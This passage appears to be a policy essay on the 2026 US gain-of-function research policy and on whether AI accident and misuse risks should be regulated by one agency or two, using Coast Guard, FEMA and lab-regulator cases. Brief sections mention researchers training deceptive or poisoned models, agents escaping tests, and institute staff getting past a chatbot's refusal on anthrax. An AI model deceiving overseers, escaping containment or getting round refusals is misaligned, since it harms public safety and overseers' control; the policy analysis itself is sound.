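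The third outcome concerns resistance to useful treatments. No doctor prescribes her antibiotic yet, so resistance to it may not count. But bacteria that resist one drug sometimes resist another, and she won't know whether hers do until she has done the experiment. Before signing the form, she also has to judge whether a slightly more resistant strain in a locked laboratory would have significant consequences for society. The policy's example is a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system, which seems unlikely here.

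If she answers "neither" and is wrong, she has to stop immediately and tell her university and the funding agency within 24 hours. If she fails to recognise or report an unexpected result, she can lose the grant and be ineligible for others for up to five years. The review body can audit up to a quarter of the negative answers every year. The university also has to certify her application, and a false statement could lead to a fraud claim because the government considers compliance when deciding whether to pay.

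So a scientist may answer "potentially dangerous" to be safe. She and a university committee then write an initial analysis of risks and benefits. If the agency is interested in her proposal, they write a full analysis, with a plan for changing the experiment so that it can't produce a banned result. The review body should make its recommendation within 90 days, and the agency makes the final decision. If every cautious scientist does the same, one body will receive a great many harmless proposals from across the government.

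NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, argued in *The Wall Street Journal* that funding agencies would no longer be judging their own work. That is only partly true, because the agencies set up the review body and can reject its advice. GAO describes bills from March 2025 that would have gone further by creating an independent board to approve the funding itself. Supporters of a single biological agency also want that kind of independence.

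The policy binds universities and companies through their federal funding. An institution that gets federal life science funding must also report any such work it does with private money. The government only "strongly encourages" institutions without federal funding to follow similar procedures, and according to a footnote, stopping all such research would take new legislation.

### Forty paused projects

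In June 2025, while the White House was writing the policy, NIH ordered its staff to terminate dangerous gain-of-function projects in certain foreign countries and suspend others. Its infectious disease institute listed projects that might qualify, then removed those that the staff judged not to be dangerous. According to an NIH statement reproduced in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, the agency's leaders considered the removals inappropriate and told the staff to submit the full list.

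NIH suspended 40 projects that year, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report in *Science*. About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and responds to antibiotics, so scientists don't usually consider it a pandemic threat. Others involve only the antibodies that people produce against deadly viruses, and no pathogens. NIH has since paused at least several more.

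Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for research on HIV and tuberculosis, objected that the suspended projects had already passed expert review and complied with the biohazard rules. Its director, Mark Harrington, pointed out that studying tuberculosis requires working with the bacterium, and that not all work on pathogens makes them stronger or creates a credible danger.

The projects stay paused until NIH has issued guidance and the review body exists, under NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). The policy allowed 90 days for the body and 120 days for guidance to universities. Counting from 20 July, those deadlines fell on 18 October and 17 November. (*Science* counted from the release and gave 26 October for the body.)

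NIH seems to have missed its deadline. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes, still showed no NIH guidance in late November and advised researchers to keep checking for it. The government doesn't appear to have announced the review body either. The policy also gives agencies 180 days to issue their own guidance, so some officials may be working towards 16 January 2027. The delay is short for this dispute, but the scientists on the original list have been waiting about a year and a half.

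### Clear standard or vague ban

In *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, the health department's preparedness office (ASPR) describes the policy as a "single, clear standard" that replaces several policies it considers complex and subjective.

Lipsitch, who has wanted stricter controls for more than a decade, doesn't find it clear. He told *Science* that the way agencies implement it could range "from too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thinks the vagueness is meant to discourage infectious disease research in general. She also points out that researchers do experiments because they can't always predict the results.

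The American Society for Microbiology fears the bans will make it harder to respond to future outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, welcomed the attempt to raise standards abroad but told CIDRAP that the government should invest in safer facilities and training at home (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). In Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), the consultant Brenna Doran asks what gap another oversight committee would fill and who would choose its members.

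Officials defended the policy when they released it but have said little in public since then to answer these objections. In the HHS announcement, the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., said the government should protect Americans and not fund research that could put them at risk. The department promised that work on vaccines, treatments and diagnostic tests would continue under strong safeguards. Bhattacharya (2026), in *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, called the change "a paradigm shift" and promised to work with scientists to implement it.

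The promise about vaccines doesn't settle much. Under a footnote to the definition of the banned category, when research will help develop medical products, reviewers should weigh that benefit against the possible harm. Whether an experiment is "dangerous" may therefore depend on how useful it is, and two reasonable reviewers could agree on every fact about a virus and still disagree on whether the government may fund the work.

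### What joining the reviews changed

The 2012 list of 15 pathogens and toxins did not include SARS or any other coronavirus, and the 2017 framework covered only research funded by the health department. An experiment could therefore avoid review under the first because its pathogen was not listed, or under the second because the health department did not fund it. A single policy for every pathogen and every federal agency closes both gaps, and scientists no longer need separate definitions for misuse and accidents.

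But it also made the dispute about what counts as "dangerous". The same problem arose during the 2014 pause, when a committee of NIH scientists decided which projects counted. In 2016 the committee let coronavirus experiments at the Wuhan Institute of Virology go ahead. U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* argues from released emails that the members relied on assumptions instead of checking whether the work needed more safeguards. U.S. Right to Know campaigns against such research, so its reading of the emails isn't neutral. Reason (2025) also reports critics' complaint that none of these policies restricted the most dangerous experiments. The critics thought the officials' definition was too narrow in 2016 but too broad in 2025, when tuberculosis was on the list.

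The ban makes the definition matter more. The 2017 panel could decide that an experiment was dangerous and still approve it with extra precautions. Under the new policy, the same decision ends the project. Most of the trouble over wording therefore probably comes from the ban, not from reviewing accidents and misuse together. It's hard to be sure, because the 2024 policy, which joined the reviews without a general ban, was never properly tested.

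The joint review is also less balanced than it looks. The safeguards that the U.S. Government policy suggests for a risk plan include cybersecurity, limits on access to laboratories and materials, controls on transferring technology, and warnings to journals before publication, all of which are mainly security measures. Researchers must train their staff properly, but the examples include no protective cabinets, air filters or medical checks. The policy may leave accidents to other rules, such as the draft biosafety policy that NIH published in August.

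That assumption would be reasonable, but it means the overlaps remain. The select agent rules still apply. If a university alters a listed pathogen, its biosafety committee could review containment, its new review committee could review gain of function, and select agent inspectors could review both. The policy only encourages universities to put some members of the biosafety committee on the new one. The Fink committee's idea of one local committee for everything would have been simpler.

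### Designs that exist only on a computer

The ban doesn't cover purely computational research, even designing a new pathogen with software, unless the work involves a foreign country or institution on the government's list. The rules apply once someone proposes to make the organism. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the White House science office will instead convene an interagency group to monitor developments where AI and biology meet.

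This exemption makes good sense for accidents, because a design on a hard disk can't infect anyone. It makes less sense for misuse, because a design is a kind of instruction, and the board's first objection to the bird flu papers was that they contained instructions. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed a letter asking Congress to require screening of synthetic DNA orders, because AI could make it easier for people who want biological weapons to get the knowledge they have lacked. A group that only monitors can warn about this risk but can't stop anyone from publishing a dangerous design.

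Regulating computational work the same way would be difficult, though, because the people who build models for designing vaccines often can't predict what else the models could design.

### What "dangerous" would mean for AI research

AI developers do research that resembles gain-of-function work. They train a model to hack in order to find out how much damage a criminal could do with it, or teach a model to deceive them so they can practise catching it. In their experiments with poisoned data, for example, Clarke and colleagues had to produce bad behaviour in small models to learn how it arises. A regulator that reviewed such work for both accidents and misuse would have to define several things that the biological policies left vague.

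It would need to specify which abilities count, and compared with what. Suppose a company wants to train a model to find weaknesses in the software that runs hospitals. If criminals can already download an equally capable model, the new one adds little risk of misuse. It could still cause an accident if it escaped from the test and began looking for weaknesses in real hospitals. The regulator would therefore need to compare the model with existing ones to assess the risk of misuse, and check how strong its containment is to assess the risk of an accident. Gryphon also considered both kinds of risk.

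The rules would also have to say how likely a dangerous result must be before a review is necessary. Gronvall's point about unpredictable experiments applies even more strongly to AI, so a form that developers signed before training a model would be largely guesswork. It would be better to agree in advance on tests at set points during training and require the company to stop and report if the model exceeds a threshold. The biological policy's 24-hour deadline would be a reasonable starting point, but its penalty for failing to recognise a surprising result would not, because it discourages people from looking for such results.

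A ban on deceptive models would forbid training one even to test a lie detector. Exempting anything that a company calls safety research would be too generous, since almost every developer could claim the exemption. The regulator could instead ask whether the experiment would work with a weaker model or without internet access. A small model that can do little harm is often good enough for studying deception, much as the weakened *E. coli* of the 1970s was good enough for most work on recombinant DNA.

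## What merging and splitting agencies has cost

The July 2026 policy on gain-of-function research covers both accidents and misuse, yet most of the safeguards it suggests are security measures. A single AI regulator could also favor one risk if working on it earned the agency more credit. Separate agencies would prevent this, because neither could take the other's staff, but they would duplicate some work. The better choice depends on how badly a single agency would neglect one risk and how much work two agencies would duplicate.

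### Why effort goes where results show

The standard economic account of this problem, Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), is about how an employer should pay someone who has several duties. In one example, a school pays teachers according to their pupils' test scores. The teachers may then spend more time on the basic skills in the test and less on curiosity, creative thinking and writing. A fixed salary could therefore be better than a bonus, even if the test measures basic skills well.

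In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, an employee divides effort among several tasks, and the burden on the employee depends only on the total effort. The employer can't observe that effort and sees only a signal of how each task went, which depends partly on luck. The employer pays a fixed sum plus a commission on each signal. The employee shifts effort between tasks until another hour would earn the same on any of them, so a higher commission on one task draws effort away from the rest. Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that the harder it is to measure one duty, the weaker the rewards should be for duties that compete with it.

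An employer can also divide the tasks between workers. With two identical workers, the best arrangement in the model gives one all the tasks that are easy to measure and the other all those that are hard to measure. The first worker gets strong incentives, while the second gets weaker ones and does somewhat less work, but no longer neglects hard-to-measure tasks for easily measured ones. The two never share responsibility for a task, because the employer would then have to compensate both for the risk of bad luck on it.

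The theory that easy-to-measure tasks should be separated from hard-to-measure ones doesn't support dividing accidents from misuse, because each involves both kinds. A regulator can count the criminal accounts that companies have closed and the faults they have fixed, but not the attacks that nobody attempted or the hidden aims that nobody found in a model. A government that followed the theory literally would put routine tests and inspections in one office, and alignment research and threat analysis in another.

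Holmstrom and Milgrom also list several limits of their model. It assumes that an employer can group tasks freely, although a factory worker can't produce goods in the morning and add the quality in the afternoon. It also excludes tasks that make each other easier, a serious omission for AI because one test of a model's hacking ability helps with both risks. Officials rarely earn commissions, but budgets, promotions and praise from politicians could have a similar effect, as Tirole expects.

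### An example with invented numbers

Suppose an agency divides ten units of effort between misuse work, *m*, and accident work, *a*, and the public value of its work is 4√*m* + 4√*a*. The square roots mean that each extra unit of effort on a risk does less good than the one before, as would happen if the agency dealt with the worst dangers first. An even split is best and gives a value of about 17.9.

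Suppose politicians give the agency full credit for its misuse work but only a quarter of the credit due for its accident work. Its reward is 4√*m* + √*a*. One more unit of misuse work earns about 2/√*m* in credit, and one more unit of accident work earns about 1/(2√*a*). The agency moves effort to misuse until the two credits are equal, which happens when *m* is 16 times *a*. It spends 9.4 units on misuse and 0.6 on accidents, and the public value falls to 15.3.

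| Arrangement | Useful misuse work | Useful accident work | Public value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agency with full credit for both risks | 5 | 5 | 17.9 |
| One agency with half credit for accident work | 8 | 2 | 17.0 |
| One agency with a quarter of the credit for accident work | 9.4 | 0.6 | 15.3 |
| Two agencies that repeat no work | 5 | 5 | 17.9 |
| Two agencies that waste 26.5% of their effort | 3.7 | 3.7 | 15.3 |

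Two agencies with five units each can't take effort from each other. If they waste a share *w* of their effort on duplication, they produce 8√(5(1 − *w*)). This is more than the heavily biased agency's 15.3 unless they waste more than about 26%. But if the single agency gets half credit for accident work, two agencies do better only if they waste less than 10%. A moderate bias does little damage in this example, because the first two units of accident work are the most valuable.

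Safeguards that only a merged agency can build reduce how much two agencies can waste and still do better. If a joint incident office adds one point of public value, the heavily biased merged agency produces 16.3 points, and two agencies do better only if they waste less than about 17%. If shared safeguards were worth more than about two and a half points, the biased agency would produce more than two agencies that wasted nothing.

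One regulator with two protected budgets would get both the even split and the shared safeguards, though it would lose the time its divisions spent reviewing each other's rules. But if Congress mistakenly fixed the budgets at eight and two, the public value before any shared safeguards would be 17.0, the same as under the moderately biased director.

### The Coast Guard after 2001

The best-known merger of this kind is the US Department of Homeland Security, which Congress created in November 2002 in response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. It combined 22 existing bodies, several of which had large jobs unrelated to terrorism. The Coast Guard, which joined in March 2003, guards ports and stops smugglers, but it also rescues people at sea, inspects ships, protects fisheries and deals with oil spills.

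*Running Aground* (Cuéllar, 2007) reports that after the September 11 attacks, the Coast Guard's boats, ships and aircraft spent a third fewer hours protecting fish and other marine life, 43% fewer on marine safety and 64% fewer on environmental protection. Spending on environmental protection fell from more than $250 million in 2001 to less than $150 million in 2005. Across the Department of Homeland Security, the share of resources for work other than homeland security fell from 40% in 2003 to 10% in 2006, while the total budget stayed nearly flat.

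The merger can't explain all of these figures, even though they look like severe crowding out. The falls in hours are for the year from April 2002 to March 2003, and the Coast Guard didn't change departments until near the end of that year. The attacks are a better explanation, because they led to new port patrols within days. The Coast Guard would probably have sent its boats to the ports whichever department it was in.

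The low spending after 2003 is better evidence against the merger, although politics could explain that too. *Crisis Bureaucracy* (Cohen, Cuéllar and Weingast, 2006) suggests that presidents use reorganisations to gain more control over agencies, including work that has little to do with the stated purpose. The White House insisted that the new department cost no more than its parts, so new security duties had to compete with old ones for money.

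The Coast Guard issued about 3.8 safety or environmental rules a year in the last six years of the Clinton administration, 2.6 a year in the first two years under President George W. Bush, and two a year after it joined the Department of Homeland Security. About two-thirds of the decline therefore came before the merger. If the administration wanted less regulation, it might have achieved that without the merger.

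A merger can also help the weaker mission if the president wants it to. Cuéllar (2009), in *'Securing' the Nation*, studied the Federal Security Agency (1939–1953). Presidents and officials used the vagueness of "security" in its name to build support for social welfare and regulation. President Roosevelt had wanted the Public Health Service out of the Treasury, where health was among the lowest priorities.

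The Coast Guard's later figures are more reassuring. By 2011, it was spending 91% more hours on security missions than before the attacks and about 10% more on other missions, according to the DHS Office of Inspector General's *Annual Review of the United States Coast Guard’s Mission Performance (FY 2011)* (2012). Other missions fell from about 62% to 48% of total hours, but the total grew by about 40%. Much of the security work was therefore done in additional hours. An earlier review by the DHS Office of Inspector General (2008) also found that total hours rose in every period up to 2005.

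Hours differed widely among the other missions. Environmental protection took up fewer than 3,000 hours in 2009, or 0.4% of the Coast Guard's total. In 2010, the year of the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, it took up 29,000, while port security hours fell by nearly 24,000. Environmental protection was back below 5,000 hours a year later. A big enough accident can apparently draw effort away from security too. The merged agency could respond by moving its own boats, whereas an environmental agency with a fixed fleet would have had to borrow extra ones.

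These hours are a crude measure of effort, and the inspector general didn't check the Coast Guard's records. Hill (2015) objects in *USCG/DHS Mission Mismatch* that an hour in a small boat could count as much as an hour in a large ship. The hours also leave out the work of inspectors who don't use a boat. Auditors once excluded marine safety and environmental protection from their analysis for this reason, which Cuéllar found hard to accept.

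Measures of results can also mislead. The Coast Guard judges its fisheries work by the share of boarded vessels that follow the rules, which was 97.4% in 2011. If it boarded fewer vessels, that share could stay high while more fishermen broke the rules undetected.

### Urgent work against everything else

GAO's *Coast Guard*, testimony from 2003, reported that search and rescue stayed at about the same level after the September 11 attacks, while fisheries enforcement and drug interdiction fell sharply. This fits the theory that effort follows visible results, since a family drowning because no boat came gets more public attention than illegal fishing. It doesn't fit the idea that security missions simply gained at the expense of safety missions, because the law that created the Department of Homeland Security counts drug interdiction as a security mission.

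The Coast Guard made similar trade-offs in the 2020s, when far more migrants began arriving by sea, according to GAO's *Coast Guard* (2026). It spent 66% more hours intercepting migrants in fiscal year 2023 than in fiscal year 2021. Of the 80 ships it sent to a Caribbean operation from August 2022 to September 2024, 38 came from other missions, according to Military Times' *Coast Guard hurt drug interdiction by focusing on migrants, GAO says* (2026). Officials defended the choice as life-saving work. Migrant and drug interdiction are both security missions in law, so separating safety from security wouldn't have prevented the conflict between them.

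A misuse agency for AI could have the same problem. If voice-cloning fraud became a scandal, the agency's director might move staff from work on biological weapons to work on fraud, and having a separate accident agency would not prevent that.

Congress had foreseen the danger to the Coast Guard's older missions. The 2002 law bars the secretary of homeland security from substantially reducing any of them and requires the inspector general to review them every year. But environmental spending stayed low over the next few years, and the secretary kept broad powers to set priorities. A separate budget probably protects a mission much better than a general promise not to neglect it.

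### FEMA and Hurricane Katrina

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which coordinates the federal response to disasters, also joined the department in 2003. Two years later, Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans and killed more than 1,000 people, and FEMA's response was slow and confused. Many critics blamed the merger. FEMA had been an independent agency whose director could go straight to the president, but it was now part of a huge department preoccupied with terrorism. The department had also moved some of FEMA's grants for disaster preparation to another office.

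In 2006 Congress kept FEMA in the Department of Homeland Security but gave it back its responsibility for preparedness and barred the secretary from substantially reducing its functions. This was a compromise between merging and splitting, much like a regulator with a protected division.

The merger was probably only part of the problem. FEMA's director had little background in emergency management before he joined the agency, and state and city officials also made serious mistakes. FEMA had responded badly to Hurricane Andrew in 1992 too, when it was independent. And the Coast Guard, which belonged to the same department and had taken on even more security work, rescued nearly half of the 75,000 people stranded in New Orleans, according to a newspaper report that Cuéllar cites.

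Even without a merger, an agency can neglect a mission if it gets new duties but no new staff. Cuéllar's other example is the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms, which inspects licensed gun dealers. Lawmakers pressed it to take on more criminal gun cases without increasing its resources to match. It inspected 54.7% of dealers in 1969 and 4.8% in 1998. Growth in the number of dealers explains some of this fall, but the number of inspectors hardly changed between 1973 and 1994. Congress could do the same to an AI regulator by making it responsible for a new risk every year without raising its budget.

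### Laboratory regulators in Canada and Britain

In Canada, one regulator, the Public Health Agency of Canada, covers both safety and security in laboratories that handle human pathogens. The agency's *PHAC Biosecurity Program Annual Report 2018–2019* describes its mission as a "safety and security regime". The agency licenses laboratories, and its inspectors check both biosafety and biosecurity, as its *Inspection Summaries 2024-2025* (2026) shows. Licensed laboratories must report incidents to the agency without delay. The system isn't completely unified, because the Canadian Food Inspection Agency deals with foreign animal diseases.

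In Britain, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates safety in workplaces of all kinds, enforces the rules at high-containment laboratories. HSE's *Investigating Major Biological Agents Incidents* assigns these laboratories to a specialist unit and lower-risk hospital laboratories to general inspectors. HSE also expects the health and environment departments to be involved in a major incident. Reports can also come under different rules. A list of incidents at one government institute, released under the title *Freedom of Information request on any near safety breaches*, separates those the institute had to report under workplace or animal pathogen rules from those it reported to HSE voluntarily.

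Canada publishes much better figures. *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2024* (Tran, Gauthier and colleagues, 2025) counted 185 incident reports from a system with 1,052 active licences. Of these, 71 were confirmed exposures, affecting 132 people. One person had a confirmed infection and two had suspected ones. In Britain, high-security laboratories reported more than 100 accidents or near misses in five years, according to a newspaper's finding relayed in Labmate Online's *Over 100 Accidents in Five Years at High Security Laboratories* (2014). HSE considered over 70 serious enough to investigate.

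The British and Canadian figures are too different to show whether British laboratories have fewer accidents. The British figure covers only laboratories that handle the most dangerous organisms, and it is more than ten years old. The Canadian figure covers every licensed laboratory that handles pathogens from risk group 2 upwards, and nearly two-thirds of the pathogens in its confirmed exposures were from risk group 2. The British total also includes near misses, while the 71 Canadian exposures don't. Neither count allows for how many people work in the laboratories or how often they handle pathogens. Tran and colleagues note that no other country has a comparable national system.

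A rise in reports may also reflect better reporting. Canada's rate of confirmed exposures was 67.5 per 1,000 licences in 2024, compared with an average of 55.5 from 2016 to 2023. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and part of any increase may come from the agency's efforts to teach laboratories how to report. The median delay between an incident and the report fell from 16 days in 2016 to five in 2024. A regulator can evidently enforce security rules without deterring all laboratories from reporting.

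Private companies may be an exception. They held about half of Canada's licences in 2024 but reported only six of the 71 confirmed exposures. Their work may be safer, or they may report less of what goes wrong. An AI regulator would need to find out which, because it would deal mostly with private companies.

Both countries have had serious failures. In 2019 the Canadian agency removed two scientists from its own high-containment laboratory in Winnipeg over security concerns, and dismissed them in January 2021. The agency runs laboratories and also regulates them, as the CDC does in the United States. Its combined mission didn't prevent the problem, and a separate security regulator might have found the case less awkward to investigate.

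In Britain, a government animal health laboratory in Exeter sent tuberculosis samples to another laboratory between 2009 and 2011 without properly killing the bacteria. SHP Online's *Lab personnel weren't protected from live TB bacteria* reports that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) issued a Crown censure, the formal rebuke it uses for government bodies because it can't prosecute them. The Independent described another British case, in which students worked with live bacteria that can cause meningitis because staff thought heat had killed them. HSE said the sector had a good safety record.

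These British cases closely resemble the American anthrax shipments, which happened under a combined program. Failing to kill a sample seems to be a common mistake whatever the regulator's structure. None of the British figures measures theft, so the comparison can't show which country is better at preventing misuse. Canada does collect reports of missing material, but it groups them with other incidents that involved no exposure, such as a laboratory finding a pathogen it didn't know it had. Incidents in that category involved 500 pathogens and toxins from 2016 to 2024, according to the Public Health Agency of Canada's *Most common pathogens in non-exposure incidents*.

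### Money and experts for AI

On 24 October 2026, the British government announced an extra £120 million for its AI Security Institute. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* puts this at $161 million. The same package, set out in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), includes £165 million for biosecurity and £130 million for two cyber-defence programmes.

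Together the biosecurity and cyber programmes will get almost two and a half times the institute's increase, and they are mainly meant to protect the country from threats such as hackers and dangerous pathogens. Some of this spending will also help against accidents, since better cyber defences can stop a stray AI agent too. But a government can favour one risk through the rest of its budget even if its AI institute treats both equally.

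The American center started with far less. In March 2024 Congress provided up to $10 million to set up the institute that later became CAISI. The two sums aren't directly comparable, because the British one adds to an established institute's budget. Still, $10 million could hardly pay for two offices, each with its own secure computers and hacking experts.

Experts may be harder to get than money. The AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff in mid-2026, and *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with bringing top technical talent into government on lower salaries than companies pay. Two British agencies would have to compete for these people with each other as well as with companies.

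The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four of the institute's experts trying to get a chatbot to help with an anthrax weapon. When it refused, they turned to a custom algorithm. People who can defeat a model's safeguards would also be useful for testing whether a misaligned model could get round its developer's controls. If all four worked for a misuse agency, the accident agency would have to find other people with the same skills.

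In a second invented example, an institute has 100 technical staff. Thirty do work needed for both risks, such as running capability tests, maintaining test software and protecting access to unreleased models, and the other 70 specialise in one risk. If the institute becomes two agencies of 50 and each needs its own 30 people for the common work, only 40 specialists remain. Duplication then takes up 30% of the staff, more than the 26% at which two agencies stop outperforming even the heavily biased single agency. If the agencies shared test results and duplicated the work of only 15 people, they would lose 15% and outperform that agency, but not the moderately biased one.

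A second British agency could presumably share the institute's testing tools easily, since Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that AI safety non-profits around the world have adopted them. Sharing access to unreleased models would be harder, because it depends on the companies' goodwill. A company that gives one agency early access might refuse a second request, or offer access only to the agency it expected to be more lenient. A law could require access for both, but the company's engineers would still have to support two sets of tests shortly before a release.

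It is also hard to predict which risk a single AI regulator would neglect. After the British and American institutes turned towards security in 2025, accidents seemed more likely to be neglected. But the incidents of 2026 made escaped agents front-page news, and a director who wanted credit from politicians might now move staff away from biological misuse. The invented agency would lose just as much public value if it were biased in the opposite direction.

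Researchers could measure the shifts at the Coast Guard only because it had recorded its hours by mission before the attacks. Before any merger or split, an AI regulator could start recording how much staff time it spends on accidents, on misuse, and on work that serves both. It would also need to measure what that time achieved. Otherwise, it could make a neglected mission look healthy by assigning people to it who had nothing useful to do.
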